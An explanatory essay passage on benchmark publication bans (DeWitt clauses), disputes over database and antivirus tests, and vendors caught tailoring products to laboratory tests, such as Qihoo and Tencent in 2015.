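Oracle could have raised two objections to how the researchers tested it. One was that it had only about 50 kilobytes of memory for holding data, while commercial INGRES had 800. The researchers had meant to give each system about a megabyte, but Oracle did not run reliably with that much. The difference probably mattered little, because INGRES ran almost as fast with 40 kilobytes, and a simple selection reads each page of data only once.

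The other objection, that an expert from Oracle might have found a setting the researchers missed, is harder to dismiss. Employees of the companies behind commercial INGRES and the IDM 500 helped to run the tests on their own products, but the paper's acknowledgements name only two people for help with Oracle, both at Tektronix, another company. DeWitt did warn readers, in a note dated 14 December 1983, that the figures described the products at one moment and did not settle which was best.

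### Larry Ellison's complaint

DeWitt has described the reaction at least twice. In his chapter on the benchmark, drafted in about 1991, he wrote that one company's chief executive, whom he did not name, "repeatedly contacted" the chairman of Wisconsin's computer science department to complain that the researchers had represented a product unfairly. The better-known version is in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), which quotes him as saying that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, telephoned the chairman and told him, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept DeWitt, who later became chairman.

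The claim that Oracle demanded a dismissal thus rests on DeWitt's memory, some twenty years later, of a call that another man answered. The passage in the chapter mentions complaints but no such demand, though a technical handbook might well leave it out. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking*, a retelling of the story, adds that Ellison stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates, but only as something people say.

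DeWitt is also the main source for how the clauses spread. He told Dyck that, except for IBM, "everybody soon inserted this clause", and DeWitt and Levine also attribute the clauses to the benchmark. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, attribute the first one to Oracle, citing Wikipedia. They and Dyck date the study to 1982, which is probably too early for the Oracle results. The abstract of the conference version by Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill mentions only INGRES and the IDM 500, and the version with Oracle's timings carries the December 1983 note.

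Whatever the exact sequence, the clauses changed who could publish benchmark results. DeWitt and Levine point out that by the time vendors founded the TPC in 1988, only the vendors could publish them, because their licences stopped anyone else from doing so. The vendor-run tests that the TPC spent years trying to police therefore existed partly because of these licences.

DeWitt thought the Wisconsin benchmark had mattered because it named products. Vendors answered each other's figures with new ones at every release, and the large gaps between products in 1983 gradually closed. He believed customers clearly gained from this, even if vendors wasted some effort. After the complaints, his group and a rival one each designed a benchmark for many simultaneous users, but to avoid another fight, each published results for only one system. Vendors ignored both benchmarks, and DeWitt wrote, "In retrospect,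 being gun shy was a mistake". Olsson and Xin note that research papers still often compare anonymous systems under names such as "DBMS-X", so readers may learn that a popular product is slow without learning which one.

### What the licences allow

Oracle still uses the clause. The reseller DLT Solutions supplies Oracle products to US federal customers under an October 2025 licence that forbids them to "publish any results of benchmark tests run on the programs and/or hardware" without Oracle's prior written consent. It does not stop customers from running tests for their own use. A customer who breaks a material term can lose the licence if they do not fix the breach within 30 days of a written warning. For a company that keeps its accounts in an Oracle database, losing the licence is a bigger threat than a claim for damages. A developer licence on Oracle's website, last updated in 2009,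 contains much the same ban.

Other companies' restrictions vary. Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database, which *The DeWitt Clause* quotes, also requires written approval before a customer discloses results. An undated Salesforce agreement in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* goes further and forbids customers to benchmark the service or even monitor its availability. Some antivirus licences have barred testing too.

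The same essay quotes an IBM licence that lets anyone publish results on three conditions. The tester must disclose the complete method, including the hardware, installation procedure and configuration files. The tester must also install the latest updates and follow IBM's tuning advice. These conditions address the problem that other vendors give as their reason for demanding consent.

### The case for a veto

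Vendors say these clauses protect buyers. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), an analysis by the lawyers Richard Raysman and Peter Brown, sets out their argument that a reviewer who has to ask permission will receive the current version of the software and its documentation, and so will produce a more accurate review. Vendors also argue that the clause stops competitors from spreading misleading figures.

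A tester can slow a database down by accident, as Raasveldt and colleagues showed, and a competitor can do it deliberately.

A vendor can withhold consent to publish after seeing the result, as it often can with a test it has commissioned. It has most reason to do so when an accurate test makes its product look bad, and no reason to block a careless test with a favourable result.

Curated SQL, a database blog, proposes a simpler protection: testers should publish their configuration so that other people can check it, and readers should ignore results published without it. IBM's licence requires testers to publish the configuration. But the proposal works only where licences permit it. Someone who finds a mistake in a published test of Oracle's database must run the test again to prove it, and Oracle's terms require consent to publish the correction too.

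The clauses can work without a lawsuit. The FindLaw analysis cites press reports of testers who backed down after a warning, and of magazines that left a product out of a comparison because the vendor refused to supply a copy and then pointed to its licence.

### New York against Network Associates

In July 1999 Network World Fusion, an online magazine, compared six firewalls, which are programs that control traffic between a computer network and the outside world. One was Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, the company that owned McAfee antivirus software. The magazine appears to have asked for permission and been refused, but it published the review anyway. When Gauntlet did poorly, Network Associates protested and quoted a restriction on publishing that it printed on its disks and download page.

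The court's decision, *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* (on FindLaw), reproduces the text. In it, the company told customers to read the licence agreement in the box, then listed "other rules and regulations" for installing the software. Customers were not to disclose benchmark results without the company's written approval or, under one rule, "publish reviews of this product without prior consent".

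Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated and then sued. His office's *Spitzer Sues Software Developer to Protect Consumers' Free Speech Rights* (2002) alleges that the company had demanded a retraction of the review. Spitzer argued that the clause illegally suppressed discussion of a product's defects and infringed the free speech of consumers and the press, and he compared it to a carmaker using a contract to stop drivers from criticising their cars. He also made the narrower complaint that no such "rules and regulations" existed.

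Network Associates told Attorney General Spitzer in September 2001 that it had dropped the clause, and that it had never enforced the clause or refused anyone consent. The company also submitted other software companies' licences to show that such bans were normal in the industry. Spitzer's office found similar wording still in use in January 2002.

In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state on the narrow complaint, finding the wording deceptive under New York's business law. The licence agreement in the box was, by its own terms, the entire agreement between the company and the customer, and it contained no ban on reviews. A customer who followed the instructions and read both texts could reasonably conclude that the ban came from outside the contract, such as from a law. The state did not have to produce a customer who had been misled, because the legal test is whether wording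 has the capacity to deceive.

The court permanently barred Network Associates from selling software with that text. It also ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting the publication of test results again, and to count the copies it had sold with the clause. The state had asked for a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but the judge postponed setting the amount until the count was finished.

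People disagreed about how far the ruling went. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* reads it as holding the ban unenforceable, but notes that the court gave no reasons. The judge did call the language "not merely unenforceable", but did so while explaining why it was deceptive. The FindLaw analysis concludes that the court did not declare such clauses unenforceable in themselves. This narrower reading fits the order better, because the court also asked for a month's notice of any future ban on publication, which it probably would not have done if it thought all such bans were void.

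The case therefore gave little help to anyone who wanted to publish a test of an Oracle database. A vendor could avoid Network Associates' mistake by putting the ban in the licence itself, as Oracle does. The ruling also came from a state trial court (though it is called the Supreme Court), and the company said it would appeal. According to Princeton CITP, several database researchers had considered challenging such clauses in court, but none had done so.

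The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a proposed model law for software contracts, would have gone further. In 2002, its drafters added a provision that made a contract term unenforceable if it stopped an "end-user licensee" from lawfully discussing a generally available product in public. According to the FindLaw analysis, it is doubtful that a magazine reviewer would count as an end user, and critics feared that the provision would not cover software sold under individually negotiated licences. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the act by then.

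Network Associates meanwhile changed its wording. The company now asked customers to contact it before running a benchmark, to make sure they had the current version, and warned that tests of old versions could give unrepresentative results. The new wording addressed the vendors' stated concern about accuracy without giving the company a veto.

### Test us and we may test you

Some companies let competitors test their products in exchange for the right to test the competitors' products. Law Insider's *Benchmark Testing* reproduces a licence from the software company Novell that required only other software developers, and people working for them, to get Novell's consent before publishing benchmark results. Ordinary customers were free to publish. Novell also promised not to withhold its consent unreasonably. If a competitor published results without asking, Novell gained the right to benchmark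 the competitor's product, even if that product's licence forbade it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, had a broader version. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes its terms as of January 2020. Companies that accepted these terms agreed to let AWS test their products and publish the results, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks in the terms governing your products".

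Suppose a database vendor's licence forbids publishing test results, but the vendor wants to advertise that it is faster than AWS. To run the comparison, it has to use AWS and accept these terms, which means waiving its own ban for AWS. Small Datum likens the effect to copyleft, a type of software licence that lets people reuse a program only if they share their version on the same terms, but its writer is not a lawyer and only wonders whether the AWS clause would work.

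Reciprocal clauses discourage companies from testing competitors while forbidding others to publish tests of their own products. They do little for anyone else. A university researcher has no product for AWS to test, and gains no right to publish results about a vendor that forbids it. A vendor can also keep its ban by never testing a company that uses a reciprocal clause.

### Databricks and Snowflake

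In November 2021 Databricks and Snowflake, which sell data warehouses (databases for analysing large volumes of records), quarrelled over a benchmark and then loosened their licence terms. On 2 November Databricks announced a record on TPC-DS, the TPC benchmark with 99 analytical queries. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks’ Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* reports that it scored 32,941,245 on the benchmark's queries-per-hour scale with a 100-terabyte database. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021) puts this at 2.2 times the previous record, held by the Chinese company Alibaba. The result was audited, and Databricks' full disclosure report (2021) specifies a system of 256 nodes on Amazon's cloud.

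Databricks also publicised a comparison that had not gone through the TPC. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a research institute, had found Databricks to be about 2.5 times as fast as Snowflake and much cheaper. A reader could easily have assumed that the audit covered this comparison too.

Snowflake's *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021), published ten days later, called the comparison a "marketing stunt" and objected that the figures for Snowflake were neither audited nor reproducible. Snowflake ran the 99 queries itself and got very different numbers, which the table shows alongside those of Databricks. Snowflake calculated the Databricks cost from list prices.

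| Run of the 99 queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks, from its TPC submission | 3,527 s | $275 |
| Snowflake, according to Databricks | more than twice 3,760 s | $1,791 |
| Snowflake, according to Snowflake | 3,760 s | $267 |
| Snowflake, larger size not yet on general release | 2,597 s | not stated |

The two cost figures for Snowflake differ by a factor of 6.7, and the difference in running time explains a factor of about two. Snowflake also pointed out that its cheaper Standard Edition was enough for the test, which suggests that Databricks had used the price of a more expensive edition. On Snowflake's figures, the two products cost almost the same.

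No auditor checked Snowflake's numbers either. They covered only one part of the TPC-DS benchmark, as Snowflake acknowledges in a note at the end of the post, and each was the better of two consecutive runs. Snowflake did invite readers to repeat the test and gave them instructions. Repeating it took four mouse clicks and about an hour, and cost a few hundred dollars.

The offer was better than an unsupported claim, but the script ran on a sample database that Snowflake had already loaded and shared with every customer. Someone who followed the instructions could confirm the running time without learning how Snowflake had prepared the data, and the history of TPC-D shows how much work a vendor can move into the loading stage. An independent check would have to start from raw data. Curated SQL's *Benchmarking Databricks vs Snowflake* quotes Databricks engineers as saying that they stood by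 their results.

Databricks had changed its licence between the two announcements. On 8 November Olsson and Xin admitted that Databricks had used a DeWitt clause like everyone else and said that it had now removed it. The company replaced it with a reciprocal term, the "DeWitt Embrace Clause". If a competitor tests Databricks, or has someone else do so, the competitor's own ban no longer applies to Databricks, which may test the competitor's product and name it. Databricks had waited until it held a record before allowing comparisons. It had also already published unflattering figures for Snowflake, which Olsson and Xin list among the vendors with a DeWitt clause.

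Snowflake then revised its acceptable use policy. In a post, it agreed with Databricks that anyone who publishes a benchmark should do so in a "fair, transparent, and replicable manner", and that tests should leave out features still in preview. In the same post, Snowflake boasted that its larger size, then in preview, "significantly beats Databricks". It added that it would not publish industry benchmarks in future, because engineers trying to do well on them spend their time on special settings that rarely help customers.

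## How antivirus tests chose their malware, and why AMTSO was founded

Database testers can generate their own test data, as DeWitt's group did in Wisconsin, but antivirus testers need real malware. They have to find it, check that it works and decide which samples matter to users.

In early tests, the tester collected a folder of files believed to be malicious, ran each product's scanner over it, and counted how many files the scanner flagged. The scanners mostly looked for signatures, patterns taken from malware the vendor had already seen, and the files never had to run. *AV Testing Exposed*, by Košinár, Malcho and colleagues, describes this method and is mostly about what goes wrong with it. All four worked for the antivirus vendor ESET, so they had suffered from bad tests and had an interest in complaining about them, but readers can check their arithmetic.

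### Junk in the folder

Vesselin Bontchev maintained the virus collection at the University of Hamburg in the early 1990s, when researchers knew of about 2,800 viruses. His laboratory received new collections once or twice a month. His paper *Analysis and Maintenance of a Clean Virus Library* explains that only about a tenth of the files were usually left after the laboratory removed those it already had. Many of the remaining files were also useless. In some, an antivirus program had partly removed the virus, leaving code that could never run. One scanner would call such a file clean, another would name the old virus, and a third would report a new variant. A tester who counted the file as malware would mark down the first scanner, although it was strictly correct.

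Other files in the collections had never been dangerous. Some were joke programs, such as one in which animated bugs eat the text on the screen until the user presses a key. Others came from a "virus simulator", which made harmless files containing scraps of virus code that scanners supposedly looked for. Products don't all look for the same scraps, so these files can't show which products would stop the real virus. Duplicates also distort test results, because a scanner that recognises one virus gets credit for every copy of it.

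Košinár and colleagues at ESET calculate how much junk files can distort a test score. If R is the share of real malware a product detects, J the share of junk files it flags, and B the share of junk in the test set, the published score is R × (1 − B) + J × B. Suppose one product detects 99% of malware and flags 10% of junk, while another detects 95% and flags 80%. With 8% junk in the set, the first scores 91.88% and the second 93.80%. The worse product scores higher because it raises more false alarms. With these rates, it comes out ahead whenever junk makes up more than about 5.4% of the set. They put the usual proportion of junk anywhere from a few per cent to tens of per cent.

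Even with a clean set of files, a test can rank two products in the wrong order by chance. The same researchers simulated two products that detect 97.0% and 96.9% of a million files. Tests on a random 10,000 of those files ranked the products wrongly 36% of the time, and tests on 100,000 did so 8% of the time. A plain count also gives all malware equal weight. In a test of 10,000 files, a product that missed the Sasser worm while it was spreading rapidly across the internet would lose only 0.01 percentage points.

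Removing junk files takes skill, and testers often left it to the vendors by running the test first and then letting each vendor dispute the files it had missed. Better checking beforehand reduces these disputes. Before testing 21 products on about 38,000 samples, AV-Comparatives ran every sample in automated sandboxes, isolated systems for watching what a program does. According to AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, vendors then disputed 38 samples and the laboratory accepted 25 of the objections, none of which changed a ranking.

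### The WildList and the VB100 award

An early remedy was the WildList, a shared list of viruses found on users' computers. Volunteers, most of them at antivirus companies, reported the viruses they were seeing, and a virus joined the main part of the list once at least two of them had reported it. The British magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every WildList sample in its test and raised no false alarms on clean files, as The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008) explains. The list kept out junk and viruses that existed only in collections, and the ban on false alarms prevented vendors from earning the award by flagging everything.

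By 2007 the list had fallen far behind the malware people were encountering. Marx and Dessmann, of the German testing laboratory AV-Test, identify several reasons in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (2007).

- The list covered only programs that copy themselves, such as viruses and worms. In the first half of 2007, by one vendor's count, 83% of newly discovered malware consisted of Trojan horses, which pose as something useful and do not copy themselves.
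- Since 1995 the list had gained an average of 13 samples a month. AV-Test was by then collecting about 225,000 new malicious files a month, though many were slight variations on one another.
- The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, of whom 11 had reported anything.
- Each edition came out about 40 days after the month it described.

They also suspected that incentives kept the test easy. The list's owner sold certifications to antivirus vendors, and more products pass an easy test. Reporters at vendors might avoid submitting malware that their own products missed, though Marx and Dessmann call this speculation. The list did depend on a few companies. According to figures that Panda Security compiled for January to May 2008, four vendors (Panda, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec) made nearly two thirds of the reports, while McAfee made two.

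Most scanners could detect everything on the WildList, according to AV-Test figures in eWeek's *The Limits of Scanning*. Yet eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products, including those of McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro, failed the VB100 in one round on Windows Vista. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* partly explains such failures. A product could fail over a single false positive, a temporary bug or a ten-year-old virus that hardly anyone still encountered, and not every vendor received the sample collection. Because the list was easy and the award was all-or-nothing, the test mainly rewarded vendors for avoiding slips. According to AV-Comparatives, vendors' technical staff admitted in 2007 that the industry loved the list because it was easy to pass and let them advertise 100% detection.

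Trend Micro announced in June 2008 that it would leave the VB100, objecting that Virus Bulletin tested products without an internet connection and looked only at pattern matching. Panda had already stopped taking part, after proposing in early 2007 that the list cover all types of malware and come out faster. In August 2008, Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review* (2008) introduced a set of several thousand Trojans gathered over about six months.

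### Consumer Reports makes its own viruses

In 2006, the American magazine Consumer Reports set out to measure how antivirus products handle new malware, which tests on known malware cannot show. Vendors claimed that their products had heuristics, rules for recognising unfamiliar malware by its resemblance to known malware. The magazine hired a consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, which helped create 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses. The magazine then tested 12 products against these variants in a laboratory.

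Evon Beckford, who ran electronics testing at the magazine's publisher, defended the idea in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*. Beckford argued that prediction is needed because vendors can't update signatures instantly. A user who encounters a new virus before the update arrives has only the heuristics for protection.

The industry was appalled. John Hawes, who worked on Virus Bulletin's tests, said in the magazine's *Test company creates malware* (2006) that there was no need for new viruses when criminals wrote plenty. The following month, in his *Respecting the testing* (2006), he compared making new viruses to a crime. He reported that others feared the variants might escape, and that analysts resented having to write signatures for thousands of files that threatened nobody. He recommended retrospective testing instead, in which the tester stops updating a product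 on a certain day and then tries it on real malware that appears afterwards.

Larry Seltzer, a journalist who had run such a test himself, was not convinced. In *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006), he pointed out that a retrospective test must freeze the product until enough new malware has appeared, and by then the product is out of date. He also thought the moral outrage was overdone, arguing that security researchers won praise for publishing software flaws and ways to exploit them, though this had harmed far more bystanders than malware research had.

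Hawes's stronger complaint was that the magazine had not explained how it made, checked or used the variants. Without that information, nobody could tell how many of the 5,500 worked or whether they resembled anything a criminal would write. A product might have scored low because its heuristics were weak or because many of the files were broken. The magazine was trying to measure something that could not be tested with the WildList, but readers had to take its results on trust.

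### Why testers had to run the malware

Meanwhile, scanning a folder of stored files was becoming a less useful way to test antivirus products. Some products had begun to watch what a program did and stop it if, for example, it tampered with system files. A scan never starts the program, so it cannot test this kind of protection. Dave Marcus of McAfee complained to eWeek in 2008 that people misjudged newer technologies because testers tried them only against ordinary signatures.

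Other products sent a query about each suspicious file to the vendor's servers, a method vendors called cloud protection. Its main advantage is a quick response to new threats, which a test on old files doesn't measure. The servers' answer can also change from one hour to the next, so a second tester may not get the same result.

Testers sometimes tried to measure each layer separately by switching the others off, but those scores alone don't determine how many attacks the whole product stops. Suppose signatures catch 95% of attacks and behaviour monitoring catches 80%. If the two fail independently, the product misses 20% of the 5% that signatures miss, or 1% of all attacks, and stops 99%. If behaviour monitoring catches only attacks that signatures would have caught anyway, the product stops only 95%.

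The alternative is dynamic testing, in which the tester tries to infect a computer the way a user would and sees whether the product prevents it. Andreas Marx of AV-Test outlined the requirements in *Test Strategies & Common Mistakes* (2007). The test machine has to look real, because some malware behaves differently when it detects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers like because it is easy to copy afresh. The malware also needs something like an internet connection. *Standards Come to Anti-malware Testing* (Seltzer, 2008) describes one solution, an imitation internet inside the laboratory, nicknamed a "Truman box". The tester then records which actions the product blocks and whether it can undo the rest. Marx also recommended counting the warnings the product gives during normal use, including Windows updates.

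All this takes far longer than a scan, so testers can use fewer samples. Košinár and colleagues' formula implies that a product that would stop 97% of all attacks will typically score within about 0.8 percentage points of that on 500 random samples. Small differences between products in such a test therefore mean very little. Malicious websites are also hard to test with, because their contents change and some serve harmless pages when their operators notice a tester.

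### From Reykjavik to Bilbao

In 2007 researchers from almost all the antivirus companies met a few testers at a workshop in Reykjavik to discuss what to test and how. One participant, Randy Abrams of ESET, reported near-unanimous agreement that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. After further discussions at industry conferences, more than 40 people met in Bilbao in January 2008 and settled the aims of a permanent body, AMTSO. Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008) announced its founding the next month.

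AMTSO adopted its Fundamental Principles of Testing on 31 October 2008. The original list had nine principles, and AMTSO's 2018 version has ten:

1. *Testing must not endanger the public.* Testers must keep samples from escaping and must not create new malware. They may alter existing malware for legitimate reasons, though AMTSO concedes that the line between altering and creating is unclear.
2. *Testing must be unbiased.* Testers treat every product equally, whoever is paying, and disclose significant payments from vendors.
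3. *Testing should be reasonably open and transparent.* The report should state which versions and settings the tester used, when and in what environment, and where the samples came from. Testers do not have to give vendors the samples they missed.
4. *Testers must measure products in a balanced way.* They should weigh false positives against missed malware.
5. *Testers must take reasonable care to classify samples correctly.* AMTSO especially wants them to recheck any file that appears to show a miss or a false alarm.
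6. *The method must fit the purpose.* A consumer magazine should not test corporate products without telling its readers.
7. *Conclusions must follow from the results.* A narrow test does not justify a broad claim.
8. *Results should be statistically valid.* Testers should use enough samples and publish their analysis of measurement errors.
9. *Vendors, testers and publishers must have an active contact point.* They should answer questions about a test within a reasonable time.
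10. *Everyone involved must act in good faith.* AMTSO gives cheating, threats and misleading promotion as examples of bad faith.

The fifth and eighth principles deal with the errors that Košinár and colleagues calculated, but neither sets a number. Seltzer admired the document but regretted that it required statistical validity without defining it. He also warned readers not to expect many tests to comply soon, since few laboratories had the equipment or money for dynamic testing. AMTSO later published more detailed advice, including 2009 papers on validating samples and testing cloud products. AMTSO's *Documents* now also lists guidelines for testing AI agent security products, which AMTSO adopted in September 2026.

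### Judging other people's tests

At a meeting in Cupertino in February 2009, AMTSO members set up a process for reviewing tests published by others, according to Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO meets again to discuss better testing* (2009). By January 2010, a Review Analysis Board was comparing published tests with AMTSO's principles. In *AMTSOlutely fabulous* (2010), David Harley described the board's work and acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what complying with AMTSO's guidance meant or how to measure it. AMTSO did not certify tests or testers, though members had proposed that testers assess themselves.

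The board had much less power than the TPC, which can remove a bad result from its official list. AMTSO ran no tests and kept no list of results. If its reviewers found a magazine's test badly flawed, they could say so, but the magazine could go on publishing it.

Some critics also saw AMTSO as a group of antivirus vendors meeting "to whine about how awful testing is", in Harley's words, and vendors did make up most of the membership. Such a body could use its reviews to discredit any laboratory that gave its members poor scores. Most of the principles also put duties on testers, who were in the minority.

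Harley replied that vendors gain from good tests as much as anyone, and that a testing body without them would lack the people who know the technology best. AMTSO also had an advisory board of experts with no stake in promoting the industry, meant to keep it from becoming a clique. The point about expertise is persuasive, because spotting a half-disinfected file takes skills that vendors pay for. The claim that vendors gain from good tests is less convincing, because a vendor gains only if its product does well in them. The advisory board is also less convincing as a safeguard, since Harley does not mention it having any power to overrule the members.

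### Cylance and the 48 samples

Cylance, a newer vendor, used machine learning to estimate how likely a file was to be malicious. It argued that the established tests favoured its older rivals, and demonstrated its product against theirs in front of customers. Sophos, one of those rivals, ran its own comparison in 2016 and posted a video of it. Sophos wrote in *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016) that it used default and recommended settings and did not pick malware to favour its own product. Cylance then contacted the reseller that had given Sophos access to Cylance's product, raised concerns about the licence and threatened "retribution" unless the reseller demanded the video's removal.

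iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reports that Cylance's co-founder Ryan Permeh denied gaming tests and urged customers to test products themselves. Another executive, Chad Skipper, said that the product had stopped all but 12 of 3,700 samples (99.7%) in a test session. Cylance had not published the full test criteria, so outsiders could not evaluate this figure any more than they could evaluate Sophos's video.

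The advice to test for yourself looked worse the next year. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, which draws on an Ars Technica investigation, reports that a software engineer evaluating security products had used 48 samples supplied by Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all of them, and its competitors' products flagged fewer. The engineer became suspicious and examined nine files, only two of which contained malware.

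Seven of the 48 samples were therefore harmless, and Cylance's product flagged all seven. It scored 100%, while a rival that caught all 41 real threats and correctly ignored the harmless files would have scored 85%. SecurityWeek gives the false positive rate as just over 14.5%, but that is the share of samples that were harmless. Cylance's false positive rate in this test was 100%, although seven files are too few to show how its product would treat ordinary software.

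Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) explains where the files came from. The company downloaded malware that at least ten antivirus products had already flagged on a sample-sharing site. It then ran each file through a packer, a tool that compresses a program, which changes its digital fingerprint. Criminals also use packers to get known malware past signatures. Some of the files were already packed, and packing them again sometimes broke them. Staff began giving the files to prospective customers before anyone noticed that some were broken. Cylance says this was an accident, and that it now starts with working malware and checks that each altered copy still runs.

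Cylance had a reasonable argument for altering samples. If testers use only files that antivirus products have already flagged, those products will score close to 100%. Consumer Reports had wanted to avoid the same problem, but it had no antivirus product to sell, while Cylance chose both the malware and the packer for a test in which it was competing. This could have tilted the result without any deliberate cheating. A product that treats packing as suspicious will flag a packed file whether or not the file still works, so it will gain from every broken sample.

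One tester told SecurityWeek that independent laboratories can get samples from a vendor, from the scanning site VirusTotal, from a third party such as a large company, or from their own monitoring of attacks. He relied on his own monitoring and believed most laboratories did too. He accepted that the other three sources could put Cylance at a disadvantage against vendors that turn every file they receive into a signature, but thought a test with newly found threats simply exposed gaps in Cylance's coverage. Harley thought even a list that vendors had verified together would be more accurate than one vendor's samples with so much garbage among them. Vikram Phatak, head of the testing company NSS Labs, disagreed with most of the others SecurityWeek interviewed and thought Cylance's approach was sound but badly carried out.

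On 18 February 2017, two months before the story of the 48 samples broke, AMTSO (2017) responded to questions about recent tests that vendors had privately commissioned, without naming a company. It rejected switching off a product's features in a comparison that was supposed to reflect real use. It said test reports had to include evidence that the scenarios and methods supported the claims, and vendors had to have a chance to comment and to check their product's settings. AMTSO wanted all comparative tests to follow its draft standards, and it supported a tester's right to test any available product as long as the test was consistent with those drafts.

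The drafts became AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard. AMTSO's *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing* concedes that a test designed to produce a particular winner could comply fully with the standard. AMTSO relies on disclosure to reveal such a design, and on the other vendors in the test to point it out. A customer who privately runs a test with a vendor's samples has neither protection and would have to check every file, as the engineer did with the nine suspicious ones.

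## Products altered for the test

Cylance chose the malware for a comparison that included its own product. A vendor can also let someone else run the test and alter its product for it. In spring 2015, three antivirus laboratories accused two Chinese companies of doing this, within a week of each other. A similar dispute arose in 2025 over a leaderboard for AI chatbots.

### Qihoo's second engine

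The engine of an antivirus product is the part that decides whether a file is malicious. Qihoo 360's free antivirus product had four engines, including one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender and one of its own, QVM. *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, published on 30 April 2015, reported that every copy Qihoo had submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the three laboratories could determine, the copies generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings.

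The laboratories judged that customers were getting "a considerably lower level of protection" and probably more false positives. Customers could change the settings, but most never do, so laboratories usually test a product with its default settings.

Qihoo's scores had also risen quickly. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that the company had ranked in the middle until that year, then tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST round. When the laboratories asked for an explanation, Qihoo admitted to enabling detection of cracked software and directing the product's cloud queries to servers near the laboratories. It confirmed the difference in engines only after several more requests. The laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo in 2015.

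Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. It said it had turned the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers. The two accounts of what Qihoo disclosed are hard to reconcile. Even if Qihoo's is correct, people who read the published scores could not have known that they had to change the settings to get the product that was tested.

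Qihoo also argued that the laboratories classified add-ons that are popular and legitimate in China as malware, and that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign tests. The complaint about the add-ons may be fair, but it would justify a separate, labelled entry for the modified version, which is roughly what AV-TEST later adopted. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo announced it would leave all three laboratories' tests. But AV-TEST was listing Qihoo's antivirus again by August 2015, with the engines named in the entry.

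In October 2017, AV-TEST gave one Qihoo product 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Bitdefender and Avira. Both configurations scored 5.5 for speed, so the extra engines barely slowed AV-TEST's machines, though they might have slowed an old computer more. These figures are for a later version and don't measure the gap in 2015.

### Tencent's list of file names

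Qihoo had responded to the investigation by accusing two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent. The laboratories found flags marked with the names of test laboratories in all three companies' products. They found no evidence that the flags gave a significant advantage, and they accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations. Later on 30 April, AV-TEST said it had strong evidence of a different kind of manipulation by a company it did not name. The following week the laboratories identified the company as Tencent.

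AV-TEST also measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, explains in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that Tencent's speed improved so much from one month to the next that the laboratory became suspicious. It found that the product recognised the programs used in the speed test by file name and did not check them. These included well-known programs, such as AcroRd32.exe (Acrobat Reader), and less common ones. Each month, the list of unchecked programs grew by exactly the tools AV-TEST was about to use next. When the laboratory renamed the files, the product became significantly slower.

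Renaming the files was a good check because it left their contents unchanged. A product can reasonably save time by skipping a file whose contents it has already verified, and it could still do so after the file was renamed. Skipping files by name is dangerous because a criminal can name a virus AcroRd32.exe. In *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that the tests were hard to keep secret because Tencent's software sent so much data from users' computers back to the company.

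Unlike Qihoo, Tencent had given the laboratories the same software as its customers. *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, by the security writer Graham Cluley, reprints the laboratories' statement that the optimisations were in "all recent public versions". This made them closer to Oracle's discrete transactions, which critics had called a benchmark special, but Tencent's optimisations could also make customers less safe.

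The laboratories said they would revoke "all affected certifications and awards" from 2015. Tencent threatened to sue AV-TEST. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He Yini, 2015), Wu Bo, a Tencent manager, said that AV-Comparatives would leave its awards in place because the optimisations had not affected its tests. Wu also thought it worthwhile to "sacrifice minimal security for remarkable performance improvement". That trade would be sensible if customers got the improvement, but the laboratories found that normal users gained very little.

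The laboratories may be partly to blame. A commenter on Cluley's article, who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier, pointed out that a tester could randomly rename the files before every test in a few seconds. The commenter also thought that a tester who accepts a copy of the product from the vendor is in effect letting the vendor choose its score.

The first suggestion would have defeated Tencent's list. But the public version can be hard to identify. Qihoo, for example, had put its altered copies on pages of its websites that looked public. In a forum thread begun by FleischmannTV (2015), *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate*, a poster who appears to work for AV-Comparatives wrote that nearly all testers already accepted only publicly available products, and that vendors could still manipulate tests. A tester would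 need to download the product from the page that ordinary customers use, and do so in the customers' country.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

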